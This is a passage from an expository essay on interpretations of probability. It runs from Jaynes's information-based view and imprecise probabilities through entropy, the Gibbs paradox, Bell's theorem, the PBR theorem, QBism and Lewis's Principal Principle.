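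Jaynes denied that he was introducing the probability of a probability. In a passage quoted by Porta Mana and colleagues, he says that p is only a convenient label for a hypothesis, chosen to equal the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis. In the example of the box of ten coins, "the coin is ordinary" has probability 0.9 and the label 1/2, while "the coin has two heads" has probability 0.1 and the label 1. The weighted average is 0.55. Both hypotheses are about which coin it is, not about chances. Porta Mana and colleagues extend this by dividing a situation into "circumstances", each of which leads to its own probability for the outcome. This is convincing when we can list the circumstances. For a bent coin, it is harder to say what fact the label 0.62 stands for, unless it is a chance or a long-run frequency.

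De Finetti chose frequency. If your probabilities are exchangeable, so that the order of the tosses doesn't matter however long the sequence, his theorem shows that there is exactly one density f for which the probability of any particular sequence of n tosses with h heads is

∫ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ f(p) dp

Jaynes's robot would use this formula too, but p is now the share of heads in an imagined endless series, and f describes your opinion about that share. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, uses the theorem to connect personal probabilities with the models that frequentists use. Costa (2025), in *From exchangeability to rational belief*, builds on Jaynes and interprets the theorem as a principle of rational inference.

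But the theorem needs a series that could go on forever. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn that holds one red and one white. The orders red-white and white-red each have probability 1/2, so our probabilities are exchangeable. But no density gives this result, because the averages of p² and (1 − p)² would both have to be zero. Porta Mana and colleagues mention short series as one reason to look beyond de Finetti's theorem. Another reason is that the theorem starts from the judgment that order doesn't matter and leaves out the reasons for that judgment, which are often the important part in science. The theorem also can't explain the probability of life on Mars, which doesn't belong to any series of trials.

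### A range instead of a number

Ben's flat density is as exact as Ada's. It commits him to a probability of 0.1 that the coin's long-run share of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7, though he knows nothing that supports this figure. Keynes thought some probabilities have no numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce developed the view that scant evidence calls for a set of probability functions. This view gives up the assumption in Cox's theorem that one real number measures each plausibility.

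The usual picture is a committee whose members each have precise probabilities compatible with the evidence. The person believes only what all the members agree on. Ada's committee members all give heads a probability close to 1/2, while the probabilities given by Ben's are spread from 0 to 1.

An example in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) shows the appeal of this. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Ben could appeal to the symmetry between heads and tails, but here maximum entropy gives an answer only after we have listed the possible objects, and the answer depends on the list.

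Ranges also solve the problem of the car that took between one and two hours to drive 100 kilometres. The set of all distributions over its time is the same as the set of all distributions over its speed, so it doesn't matter which we use. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Seamus Bradley, 2022) also uses ranges to offer a solution to van Fraassen's factory puzzle. If we judge each of Ellsberg's bets by the lowest probability of winning that any committee member gives it, the bets score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which matches the popular choices.

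However, someone who thinks 0.4 is too exact for the toothpaste should also find the endpoints of "between 0.1 and 0.8" too exact. Carr (2019) makes this objection and proposes that we keep precise probabilities and admit that we are uncertain which ones our evidence supports. The width of a range also doesn't measure the weight of the evidence. If one witness tells Ben that his coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness tells him it favours tails, he has more evidence than before, but his range may be just as wide.

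### Ranges that widen and ranges that never narrow

Roger White published a puzzle in 2010 about a fair coin and a statement X that you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over the coin's faces so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and you see "X" on top.

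The coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so each committee member must now give heads the probability they gave X. A member who gave X 0.9, for example, must give heads 0.9. Your range for X ran from 0 to 1, so your range for heads now does too, although you gave heads exactly 1/2 before the toss. The same would have happened if you had seen "not X", so you knew in advance that looking would leave you with no idea how the coin had landed. Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation.

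Defenders of ranges reply that each committee member has reasoned correctly, and that the message does carry information about heads for anyone with an opinion about X. This explains why the range widens, but dilation can still give you a reason to avoid free information. Suppose a 45-cent ticket pays a dollar on heads, and you judge every bet by its worst expected value. Before looking at the coin, you would buy the ticket and expect to make 5 cents. After looking, the worst case is that heads has probability 0, so you would refuse. If you plan ahead, you should be willing to pay up to 5 cents to avoid seeing the coin. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for a person with precise probabilities, free information never makes the expected result of a decision worse.

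Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories than those using ranges of probabilities also allows people to rationally become less opinionated as they learn more.

Belief inertia is the opposite problem. Suppose a coin is either ordinary or two-headed, and your range for "two-headed" runs from 0 to 1. The coin then lands heads twenty times in a row. A committee member who began at one in a million is now slightly above 1/2, but one who began at one in a billion is only at about one in a thousand. Every probability between 0 and 1 is still held by some member, so your range still runs from 0 to 1, and it will stay that way however many more heads you see.

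Walley accepted this as the consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and recommended starting with slightly less ignorance. One of his models includes every prior equivalent to having seen two tosses, divided in any proportion between heads and tails. Before any data, the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, it is between 0.67 (8/12) and 0.83 (10/12), with Ben's 0.75 in the middle. After 800 heads in 1,000, it is between 0.798 and 0.800.

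But if we replace the two imaginary tosses with twenty, the range after 8 heads in 10 runs from 0.27 to 0.93. Someone has to choose the number of imaginary tosses, just as Ruth and Martin had to choose a k. Bradley argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of ranges. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, finds it much more widespread than people had realised, and hard to avoid without giving up the original reason for using ranges. This is a serious difficulty for Walley's model, because the committee was meant to include everyone whose opinion fits the evidence, and nothing Ben knows excludes the priors that the model leaves out.

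### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that ranges of probabilities lead to bad decisions. Suppose you will be offered two bets on Ben's coin, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If you take both, you gain $5 however the coin lands. Someone who gives heads a probability of p expects 15 − 25p dollars from A and 25p − 10 from B. These add up to 5, so at least one is positive, and a person with a precise probability will never refuse both.

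For a person whose probabilities range from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$10 to $15, so refusing it seems permissible. But if they refuse A and then B, they pass up the certain $5 they would have gained by taking both. Elga concluded that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities.

The reply depends on how the person decides. If they judge each bet separately by its worst case, they refuse both. If they think ahead, they see that once they hold A, they would accept B, because adding it replaces a possible loss of $10 with a certain gain of $5. They should therefore accept A first. Chandler shows that some ways of deciding with ranges satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though others don't. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's assumptions as too strong and defend rules that merely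 permit a person to refuse both bets. So the bets don't refute ranges in general, but a cautious person who plans ahead and collects the $5 would also pay not to look at White's coin.

People still argue about this because the choice has practical consequences. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion and uses it to dismiss an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other. That argument relies on unsharp probabilities.

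### No probability at all

Norton thinks probability is the wrong tool for representing ignorance. He argues that if we know nothing about which of three possibilities is true, our evidence supports "the first" as much as "the first or the second", and any statement as much as its denial. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of "the first or the second" is the sum of the probabilities of the first and the second.

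Adding probabilities can turn ignorance into confidence. Suppose a quantity might have any of 1,000 values, with no evidence favouring any of them. If we give them equal probabilities, we become 99.9 percent sure that the quantity doesn't have the first value. Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy. One of his examples is an argument about why there is something rather than nothing, which holds that something was almost bound to exist because there is only one way for nothing to exist and endlessly many ways for something to. Jaynes complained about similar reasoning when he wrote of the arrogance of the uninformed, but he blamed the particular assignment of probabilities, while Norton blames the use of probabilities at all.

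Giving every uncertain statement a range from 0 to 1 would satisfy Norton's demand, since "the first" and "the first or the second" would then get the same range. He is sceptical of this solution, which would also bring back belief inertia. He thinks we can use probabilities only where facts about the subject justify them. For example, he points out that Laplace had to assume that sunrises were independent before he could calculate the probability of another one.

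Jaynes could accept much of this for a coin. He admitted that nobody is completely ignorant, and Ben knows that his coin has two sides and that he can toss it repeatedly under similar conditions. The stranger's bag is a harder case. Jaynes's robot must give some probability to toothpaste, but he never said how it should list what else a person carrying a live jellyfish might have.

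## Is probability in physics also a matter of knowledge?

A tossed coin starts out with a definite position and motion, so a person who gives heads a probability of 1/2 could have known more. Some probabilities in physics seem different. Ice melts in hot coffee regardless of what anyone knows, and about half the atoms in any lump of radium decay within 1,600 years. If the probabilities behind these facts are properties of the coffee and the radium, Jaynes was wrong to say that all probabilities describe information.

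### Heat as a problem of inference

A cup of coffee contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules. Physicists call a complete list of their positions and velocities a microstate. Nobody can write such a list, but people can measure temperature, pressure and volume, which make up the macrostate. An enormous number of microstates fit each macrostate. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat by the motion of molecules, assigns probabilities to these microstates.

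Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, treated statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference. As with the die whose average score was 4.5, we know only an average, in this case the energy of a system. Maximum entropy then gives a microstate with energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For example, if the air were at 0 °C all the way up, a nitrogen molecule would be about half as likely to be in a given cubic metre 5.5 kilometres up as in one at sea level. Physicists had used this formula since the nineteenth century. For Jaynes, it described what someone who knows only the average energy should expect.

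The physicist Christopher Fuchs adopted this reading in a 1997 letter, which he reprinted in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*. He called the exponential form "a theorem of the laws of inference, not physics". This is slightly too strong, because the calculation also needs a reference measure. For this measure, physicists picture each microstate as a point in a space with an axis for every position and momentum, and they give equal weight to equal volumes of the space. One reason is Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics. As the molecules move, a collection of microstates changes shape but keeps the same volume.

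Jaynes thought that treating such problems as inference also removed old puzzles. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, he asked why sugar spreads out in water. The water hits each sugar molecule equally from all sides, so the molecule's expected velocity seems to be zero, yet sugar drifts from where there is more of it to where there is less.

Suppose three neighbouring boxes in a long row hold 100, 150 and 200 sugar molecules. Every minute, each molecule moves one box to the left or right, with probability 1/2 for each. A molecule now in the middle box is equally likely to go either way next. But of the 150 molecules that have just arrived there, about 100 came from the right and 50 from the left, so any one of them was probably moving left. Averaged over the last minute and the next, its expected velocity is 1/6 of a box per minute to the left. Multiplying by 150 molecules gives the correct net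 flow of 25 a minute. The laws of motion are the same in both directions of time, but our information about the past differs from our information about the future. The prior in this calculation is a count of molecules, though, so a frequentist could do it too.

Ludwig Boltzmann's equation of 1872 describes how collisions change the positions and velocities of the molecules in a gas. The mathematician Mark Kac could derive an equation of this kind in a simplified model, but only if the molecules' probabilities were independent of each other at the start. He therefore asked "why nature prepares for you at time zero such a strange factorized distribution". Jaynes answered that "Nature does not prepare distributions, factorized or otherwise; she prepares states", but Kac thought he was joking.

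Jaynes meant that a gas is always in one microstate, and that the distribution describes somebody's incomplete information about it. Independence then means that learning where one molecule is gives us no information about where the others are. Independence fails when molecules attract or repel each other, and Jaynes thought this explained why Gibbs's methods, which allow for dependence, predict better than Boltzmann's. But Kac could have rephrased his question to ask why real gases are in microstates for which a given distribution predicts well.

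### Two kinds of argon

Entropy is a test of Jaynes's reading, because engineers use it to calculate how much work a machine can do. Suppose a wall divides a container in two, with half a mole of one gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different and we remove the wall, they mix and the entropy rises by R log 2, or about 5.8 joules per degree, where R is the gas constant. If they are the same gas, the entropy doesn't change. The increase doesn't depend on how different the gases are, so if we could make them more and more alike, it would stay at 5.8 until they were identical and then drop to zero. Physicists call this the Gibbs paradox, and textbooks usually say that only quantum theory resolves it.

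In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) found a simpler answer in work that Gibbs published in the 1870s. Entropy belongs to the macrostate, which depends on the quantities the experimenter measures or controls. When two samples of the same gas have mixed, we can restore the original macrostate by putting the wall back. When different gases have mixed, we have to return each kind of molecule to its own side, so the jump is in what we mean by "restore". *Foundations of a Finite Non-Equilibrium Statistical Thermodynamics* (2022) gives a similar account, in which the experimenter's knowledge of the possible microstates changes suddenly while the gases change gradually.

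Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart. Mixing them doesn't change the entropy as far as today's chemists can measure. Then somebody discovers an element, "Whifnium", that lets one kind through and blocks the other. At room temperature, the blocked kind does about 860 joules of work by pushing a Whifnium piston as it expands into the whole container. A second piston that blocks only the other kind yields another 860, and the total is enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight nearly 18 metres. Chemists who know about Whifnium correctly say that mixing the two argons increases the entropy by 5.8 joules per degree, even if every atom follows the path it would have followed before the discovery.

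An observer who has never heard of Whifnium would see the pistons turn heat entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law. Jaynes therefore restricted the law to the claim that nobody can reliably reduce entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it. He derived this from Liouville's theorem. A reliable process must work for every microstate that fits the starting conditions, and it can't squeeze all those microstates into a smaller volume of phase space, just as nobody can pump a full tank of water into a smaller one.

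He also applied this version of the law to muscles, which seem too efficient for engines running at body temperature. He calculated that their efficiency could be as high as 76.5 percent if the energy from each molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, stays in a single vibration until the muscle uses it. If the energy spread to ten vibrations, the limit would be 8 percent. The best figure he found for real muscles was about 70 percent, but he admitted that the measurements were too uncertain for the close agreement to mean much.

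It is less clear that entropy depends on *knowledge*. A chemist who has read about Whifnium but doesn't own any can't extract work from the mixing. Jaynes tended to mention information and control together, but the argon example depends on control. Once we have listed the variables we control, the entropy is as much a fact about the gas as its volume is. The physicist Jean Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, therefore thought that students would understand the subject better without words like "information" and "knowledge".

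### Why the ice melts

The philosopher David Albert made the best-known objection to the ignorance view in *Time and Chance* (2000). Huggett summarizes the objection in his review of the same title. We start with a statement of our ignorance about the microstate of an ice cube in coffee, work out how that ignorance develops, and conclude that the ice will melt. But our ignorance can't cause the ice to melt, so Albert concludes that the probabilities must describe something about the ice and the coffee.

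In *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, Fuchs, Carlton Caves and Rüdiger Schack reply that a person's ignorance is part of the reason for the prediction but "not part of the reason for the melting". If somebody learned the exact microstate, the ice would still melt, though that person could extract more energy from the process.

This reply is correct but incomplete. The microstate and the laws of motion make a particular cube melt, and information about the macrostate justifies predicting that it will. Neither explains why such predictions succeed with every ice cube anyone has tried. Bricmont (2019), in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws*, raises the same question about the flow of heat, asking whether probabilities that aren't objective can explain an objective fact.

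Jaynes answered that nearly all the microstates that fit the present macrostate lead, by ordinary mechanics, to the same visible result, and asked what else there was to explain. Two things remain, and the first is what "nearly all" means. There are infinitely many microstates, so it has to mean nearly all of the volume, and someone who measured the collection differently could put most of the weight on microstates in which the ice cube grows. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, replies that we don't need one correct distribution, because any distribution we should take seriously gives practically the same probabilities for experimental results. The thin stripes in Jaynes's coin-tossing diagram work the same way, since almost any smooth spread of launches gives heads about half the time. Myrvold concludes that these probabilities combine what people believe with facts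 about physics, and he has since called them "epistemic chances". If he is right, Jaynes's robot doesn't need a unique prior to predict that ice melts.

We also have to explain why the microstates that actually occur belong to the majority. Suppose we find a half-melted ice cube in warm coffee. Nearly all the microstates that fit what we see lead to a smaller cube ten minutes from now. But the laws of motion work equally well backwards, so nearly all of them also came from a smaller cube that grew spontaneously over the last ten minutes. The actual cube was bigger ten minutes ago, so its microstate is one of the very rare ones with that past.

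Jaynes could treat this like the sugar and say that we should use the information we have about the past, such as that ice cubes come out of freezers. Albert traces the reason that information is true back to the beginning of the universe, which must have been in a state of very low entropy. We need that fact about the world to explain why our predictions work in one direction of time and fail in the other. But it isn't a probability, and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to physical chances.

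Albert's own account also has trouble avoiding dependence on what we know. He gives equal probability to all microstates compatible with the facts we have, and Huggett points out that this brings back the subjective element Albert had rejected. Using only the present macrostate isn't enough, because Albert describes a device that could put a system into a microstate from which its entropy will fall an hour later. Someone who looked only at the macrostate after 59 minutes would wrongly consider this fall almost impossible, so an objective theory has to specify which facts to use.

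Barry Loewer, who developed Albert's approach, has tried to do this. Jenann Ismael's *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) quotes his statement of the problem, that in a deterministic world there seems to be "no further fact for a probability statement to be about". Loewer starts from the best short summary of everything that ever happens, one that balances simplicity against detail. He thinks it would contain the laws of motion, the low-entropy beginning, and a uniform probability over the microstates that fit that beginning. The chance that an ice cube melts is the probability this summary implies. This gives probabilities something objective to be about, but a follower of Jaynes could accept the summary and regard it as very good information.

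Albert also suggested that the probabilities in the theory of heat might come from quantum theory. In one version of quantum theory, each particle has a tiny probability per second of collapsing spontaneously into a small region. Microstates in which ice grows are so rare and isolated that almost any such collapse would turn them into normal ones. Ismael's *Albert's Boltzmannian Story and GRW collapses* quotes the philosopher Huw Price, who questioned the need for collapses, since coffee will cool without them if its initial arrangement already leads there. If Albert is right, though, the probabilities in the theory of heat depend on those in quantum theory, where the case for chance is strongest.

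### Jaynes against Copenhagen

Even some of Jaynes's followers make an exception for quantum theory. *Maximum information entropy principle and the interpretation of probabilities in statistical mechanics* (2016) accepts that we needn't regard any one distribution as the true one, unless the probabilities are quantum.

A quantum state is a mathematical object that physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. For a radium atom, it gives the probability of decay within a year but not the date. The physicist Niels Bohr and his colleagues in Copenhagen held that the state is complete, so there is nothing further to know. Jaynes thought this was the clearest case of the mind projection fallacy. He argued that an experiment can show only that nobody found a cause, and that believers in the Copenhagen view didn't look for one.

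In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes tried to reconcile Bohr with Einstein, who thought quantum theory incomplete. He argued that Bohr was describing our information about nature, Einstein was describing nature itself, and each was right about his own subject. Jaynes wanted a future theory that would separate our information from nature, and he expected it to contain ordinary causes. A theorem that the Northern Irish physicist John Bell proved in 1964 poses a difficulty for this hope.

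### What Bell proved

A source sends out pairs of particles, one to a laboratory on the left and one to a laboratory on the right. Each laboratory measures its particle's spin along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart, and gets "up" or "down". Whenever both choose the same direction, their results are opposite.

A simple explanation could be that each particle leaves the source with a preset result for each direction, such as "up, up, down", while its partner has "down, down, up". If the laboratories choose different directions, there are three possible pairs. With these presets, the measured results are opposite for the first and second directions and the same for the other two pairs, so they are opposite for one pair in three. The same is true of any other mixed set. If the presets are "up, up, up" or "down, down, down", the results are always opposite. So whatever the presets are,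 when the laboratories choose different directions at random, the results should be opposite at least 1/3 of the time.

According to quantum theory, they are opposite only 1/4 of the time.

The argument assumes that the result in one laboratory doesn't depend on the direction chosen in the other, and that the particles' answers don't depend on which directions the experimenters are going to choose. It also assumes that each measurement has a single result. Bell later extended the theorem to theories in which the particles carry only probabilities. He wrote λ for everything about the particles that could affect the results, a and b for the two directions, and A and B for the results. If no influence passes between the laboratories, he argued, then

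P(AB|abλ) = P(A|aλ) × P(B|bλ)

Jaynes objected that the product rule really gives

P(AB|abλ) = P(A|Babλ) × P(B|abλ)

Bell had left B and b out of the probability for A because he thought including them would mean that one laboratory influenced the other. But conditional probabilities needn't express influence. If we learn the color of the second ball drawn from an urn, the probability for the color of the first can change, even though the second draw didn't affect the first. Jaynes thought the connection between the laboratories was likewise only a matter of inference.

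The urn example supports Bell. Suppose λ lists each ball's colour and the order in which the balls will come out. Someone who knows λ learns nothing about the first ball from the second. We can learn about one result from another only when we don't know what connects them, and Bell defined λ to include everything the particles brought from their common source. If we can still learn about the result on the right from the result on the left when we know λ, their common past doesn't explain the connection. Jaynes insisted on causes, so he could hardly accept a connection without one. His objection also doesn't apply to the argument with three directions, which only counts answers and doesn't use conditional probabilities.

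Jaynes's other objection was that Bell's λ never changes. He imagined hidden variables that oscillate, so that the exact time of a measurement determines its result. But each particle would still have a definite result for each direction at the moment of measurement, so the same counting argument applies.

Near the end of his discussion, Jaynes mentioned that his colleague Steve Gull had just presented a proof that two computers can't be programmed to reproduce the quantum results if they can't communicate once they are running. Jaynes saw that this might be a serious problem for him, since it seemed to leave only theories in which later events affect earlier ones. He asked for a year to look for a hidden assumption. Nobody has found one that rescues ordinary local causes. In 2022 the statistician Richard Gill published a version of Gull's proof with the gaps filled in.

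For decades, the results of these experiments could still be explained without giving up Bell's assumptions. In some experiments, the laboratories were close enough, or the measurement choices early enough, for a signal to pass between them. In others, the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. In 2015 a group in Delft closed both loopholes using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They measured a quantity that can't exceed 2 in any theory meeting Bell's assumptions but can reach about 2.83 in quantum theory, and got 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The same year, groups in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, closed both loopholes with photons and found much stronger statistical evidence against such theories.

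Most physicists therefore reject both Jaynes's criticism and his hope for ordinary local causes. His more general claim, that the probabilities reflect ignorance, could still be true. In David Bohm's theory of 1952, particles always have definite positions, every event has a cause, and probabilities arise because nobody knows the exact positions. But in that theory the measurement on the left can instantly affect the particle on the right. Another possibility is that the experimenters' choices and the measurement results were connected from the start, but few physicists find that believable.

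### Could the quantum state itself be a state of knowledge?

Jaynes suggested that two different quantum states might describe the same physical situation, as two different pieces of ordinary knowledge can. For example, "the roll was odd" and "the roll was below 4" are both true of a die that lands on 1. If quantum states worked like this, it would be less mysterious that measuring one particle immediately changes the state we assign to a distant one.

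In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved that this can't be right if a few assumptions hold. Take two quantum states, X and Y, that no measurement can always tell apart. Suppose that at least one time in ten, whichever state a physicist prepares, the particle ends up in a physical condition compatible with both. If the physicist prepares two particles separately, each in X or Y, then at least one time in a hundred both end up in such conditions, and the pair is compatible with all four possible preparations (XX, XY, YX and YY).

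For a suitable X and Y, Pusey and his colleagues found a measurement on the pair with four possible results. Quantum theory gives one result probability zero after XX, another after XY, and so on for the other two preparations. But a pair compatible with all four preparations has to give some result, and nothing in its condition shows which preparation the physicist used. So it must sometimes give a result that quantum theory rules out. Any positive number smaller than one in ten leads to the same contradiction. If X and Y are more alike, the proof uses more particles.

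In 2025 Songqinghao Yang and colleagues ran this test on an IBM quantum processor. After allowing for the machine's errors, they found that the forbidden results were too rare in most neighbouring pairs of its components for overlapping physical conditions to be a good explanation.

The theorem rules out a view Jaynes seems to have held, that particles have real physical conditions and quantum states are merely incomplete information about them. The proof assumes that two particles prepared separately have independent physical conditions. Also in 2012, Peter Lewis and colleagues, including Barrett and Rudolph, showed that without this assumption one can build a model in which quantum states do overlap. The theorem also doesn't apply if the particle has no physical condition that determines the probabilities of its results.

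### QBism

Caves, Fuchs and Schack took this second way out when they developed QBism, which treats a quantum state as one person's degrees of belief about measurement results. Because the state doesn't describe a hidden condition of the particle, neither Bell's theorem nor that of Pusey and his colleagues rules it out. When a physicist in the left laboratory gets "up", she changes her own expectations about the right laboratory, and nothing travels between them. Jaynes gave almost the same account of what Bohr meant, but he added that the real situation on the right stays as it was. QBists think that no particle has preset results for directions nobody has measured.

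Caves, Fuchs and Schack hold that a probability is a belief even when it equals 1. Suppose a physicist measures the left particle of an entangled pair and gets "up". She is then certain that measuring the right particle along the same direction will give "down". Einstein and Jaynes would say that the right particle must already be "down" along that direction. Caves, Fuchs and Schack say that she is only expressing a belief, and that the result doesn't exist until someone makes the measurement.

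QBists also reject Jaynes's claim that the same information should lead everyone to the same probabilities. Fuchs accepted that claim in 1997, when he wrote that two physicists working on one experiment would derive the same distribution. He later moved to de Finetti's view, on which two physicists can assign different quantum states to the same particle without either being mistaken. QBists treat the usual quantum rule for calculating probabilities as a standard for keeping one person's beliefs consistent, in addition to the sum and product rules. But they think people learned this standard from experience, so it depends partly on what the world is like.

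The question about the ice cube comes up again here. Physicists everywhere give a radium atom the same probability of decay, and the frequencies they observe match it. QBists can explain why physicists agree by pointing to their shared training and evidence, but it is harder to explain why the evidence keeps turning out the same way. Fuchs and his colleagues accept that there is no deeper mechanism. This is close to the position Jaynes accused Bohr of holding, although QBists don't claim that the quantum state describes nature.

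Physicists have not settled the question. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 physicists, 36 percent favoured the Copenhagen view and 17 percent preferred views, such as QBism, that treat the quantum state as knowledge or belief.

### Using chances as information

A person who decides that radium atoms do have real chances of decaying doesn't have to give up Jaynes's account of inference. David Lewis's 1980 rule, which he called the Principal Principle, connects the two:

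P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

Here E is any other evidence that doesn't give away the result, as a click from a detector would.

Suppose a sealed box holds a single atom, which is equally likely to be radium-226 or radon-222. A radon atom has a 1/2 chance of decaying within 3.8 days, and a radium atom has a chance of about five in a million. The probability that the atom in the box decays within 3.8 days is therefore very nearly 1/4. Neither kind of atom has a 1/4 chance of decaying in that time, so this number describes our information. If 3.8 days pass without a decay, the probability that the atom is radon falls from 1/2 to 1/3 by Bayes's theorem, because a radon atom is about half as likely as a radium atom to last that long.

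Jaynes's robot could do all of this. A believer in chances would treat "the chance is 1/2" as one of the facts about the world that the robot reasons about, and would use the sum rule, the product rule and conditionalization as before. The Principal Principle also leaves open how to choose a prior when nobody has said that the two kinds of atom are equally likely, so the believer has as much reason to use maximum entropy and symmetry as Jaynes did. The believer does have to reject Jaynes's claim that probability refers only to information.

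Lewis held that if the laws of physics fix what will happen, the only chances are 0 and 1. On his view, nothing that happens to a coin or an ice cube in a world governed by Newton's laws has a chance of 1/2. Loewer extended Lewis's ideas to allow chances between 0 and 1 in such worlds, but on his account a person with enough information about the microstate should ignore them.

Lewis and Jaynes would both assign the radon atom a probability of 1/2. Lewis could say that there is nothing more to know beforehand about when the atom will decay. Jaynes would say that the 1/2 reflects a gap in our knowledge and tell physicists to look for the cause. The Bell experiments don't rule out a cause, but a general theory of such causes would have to give up at least one of Bell's assumptions.
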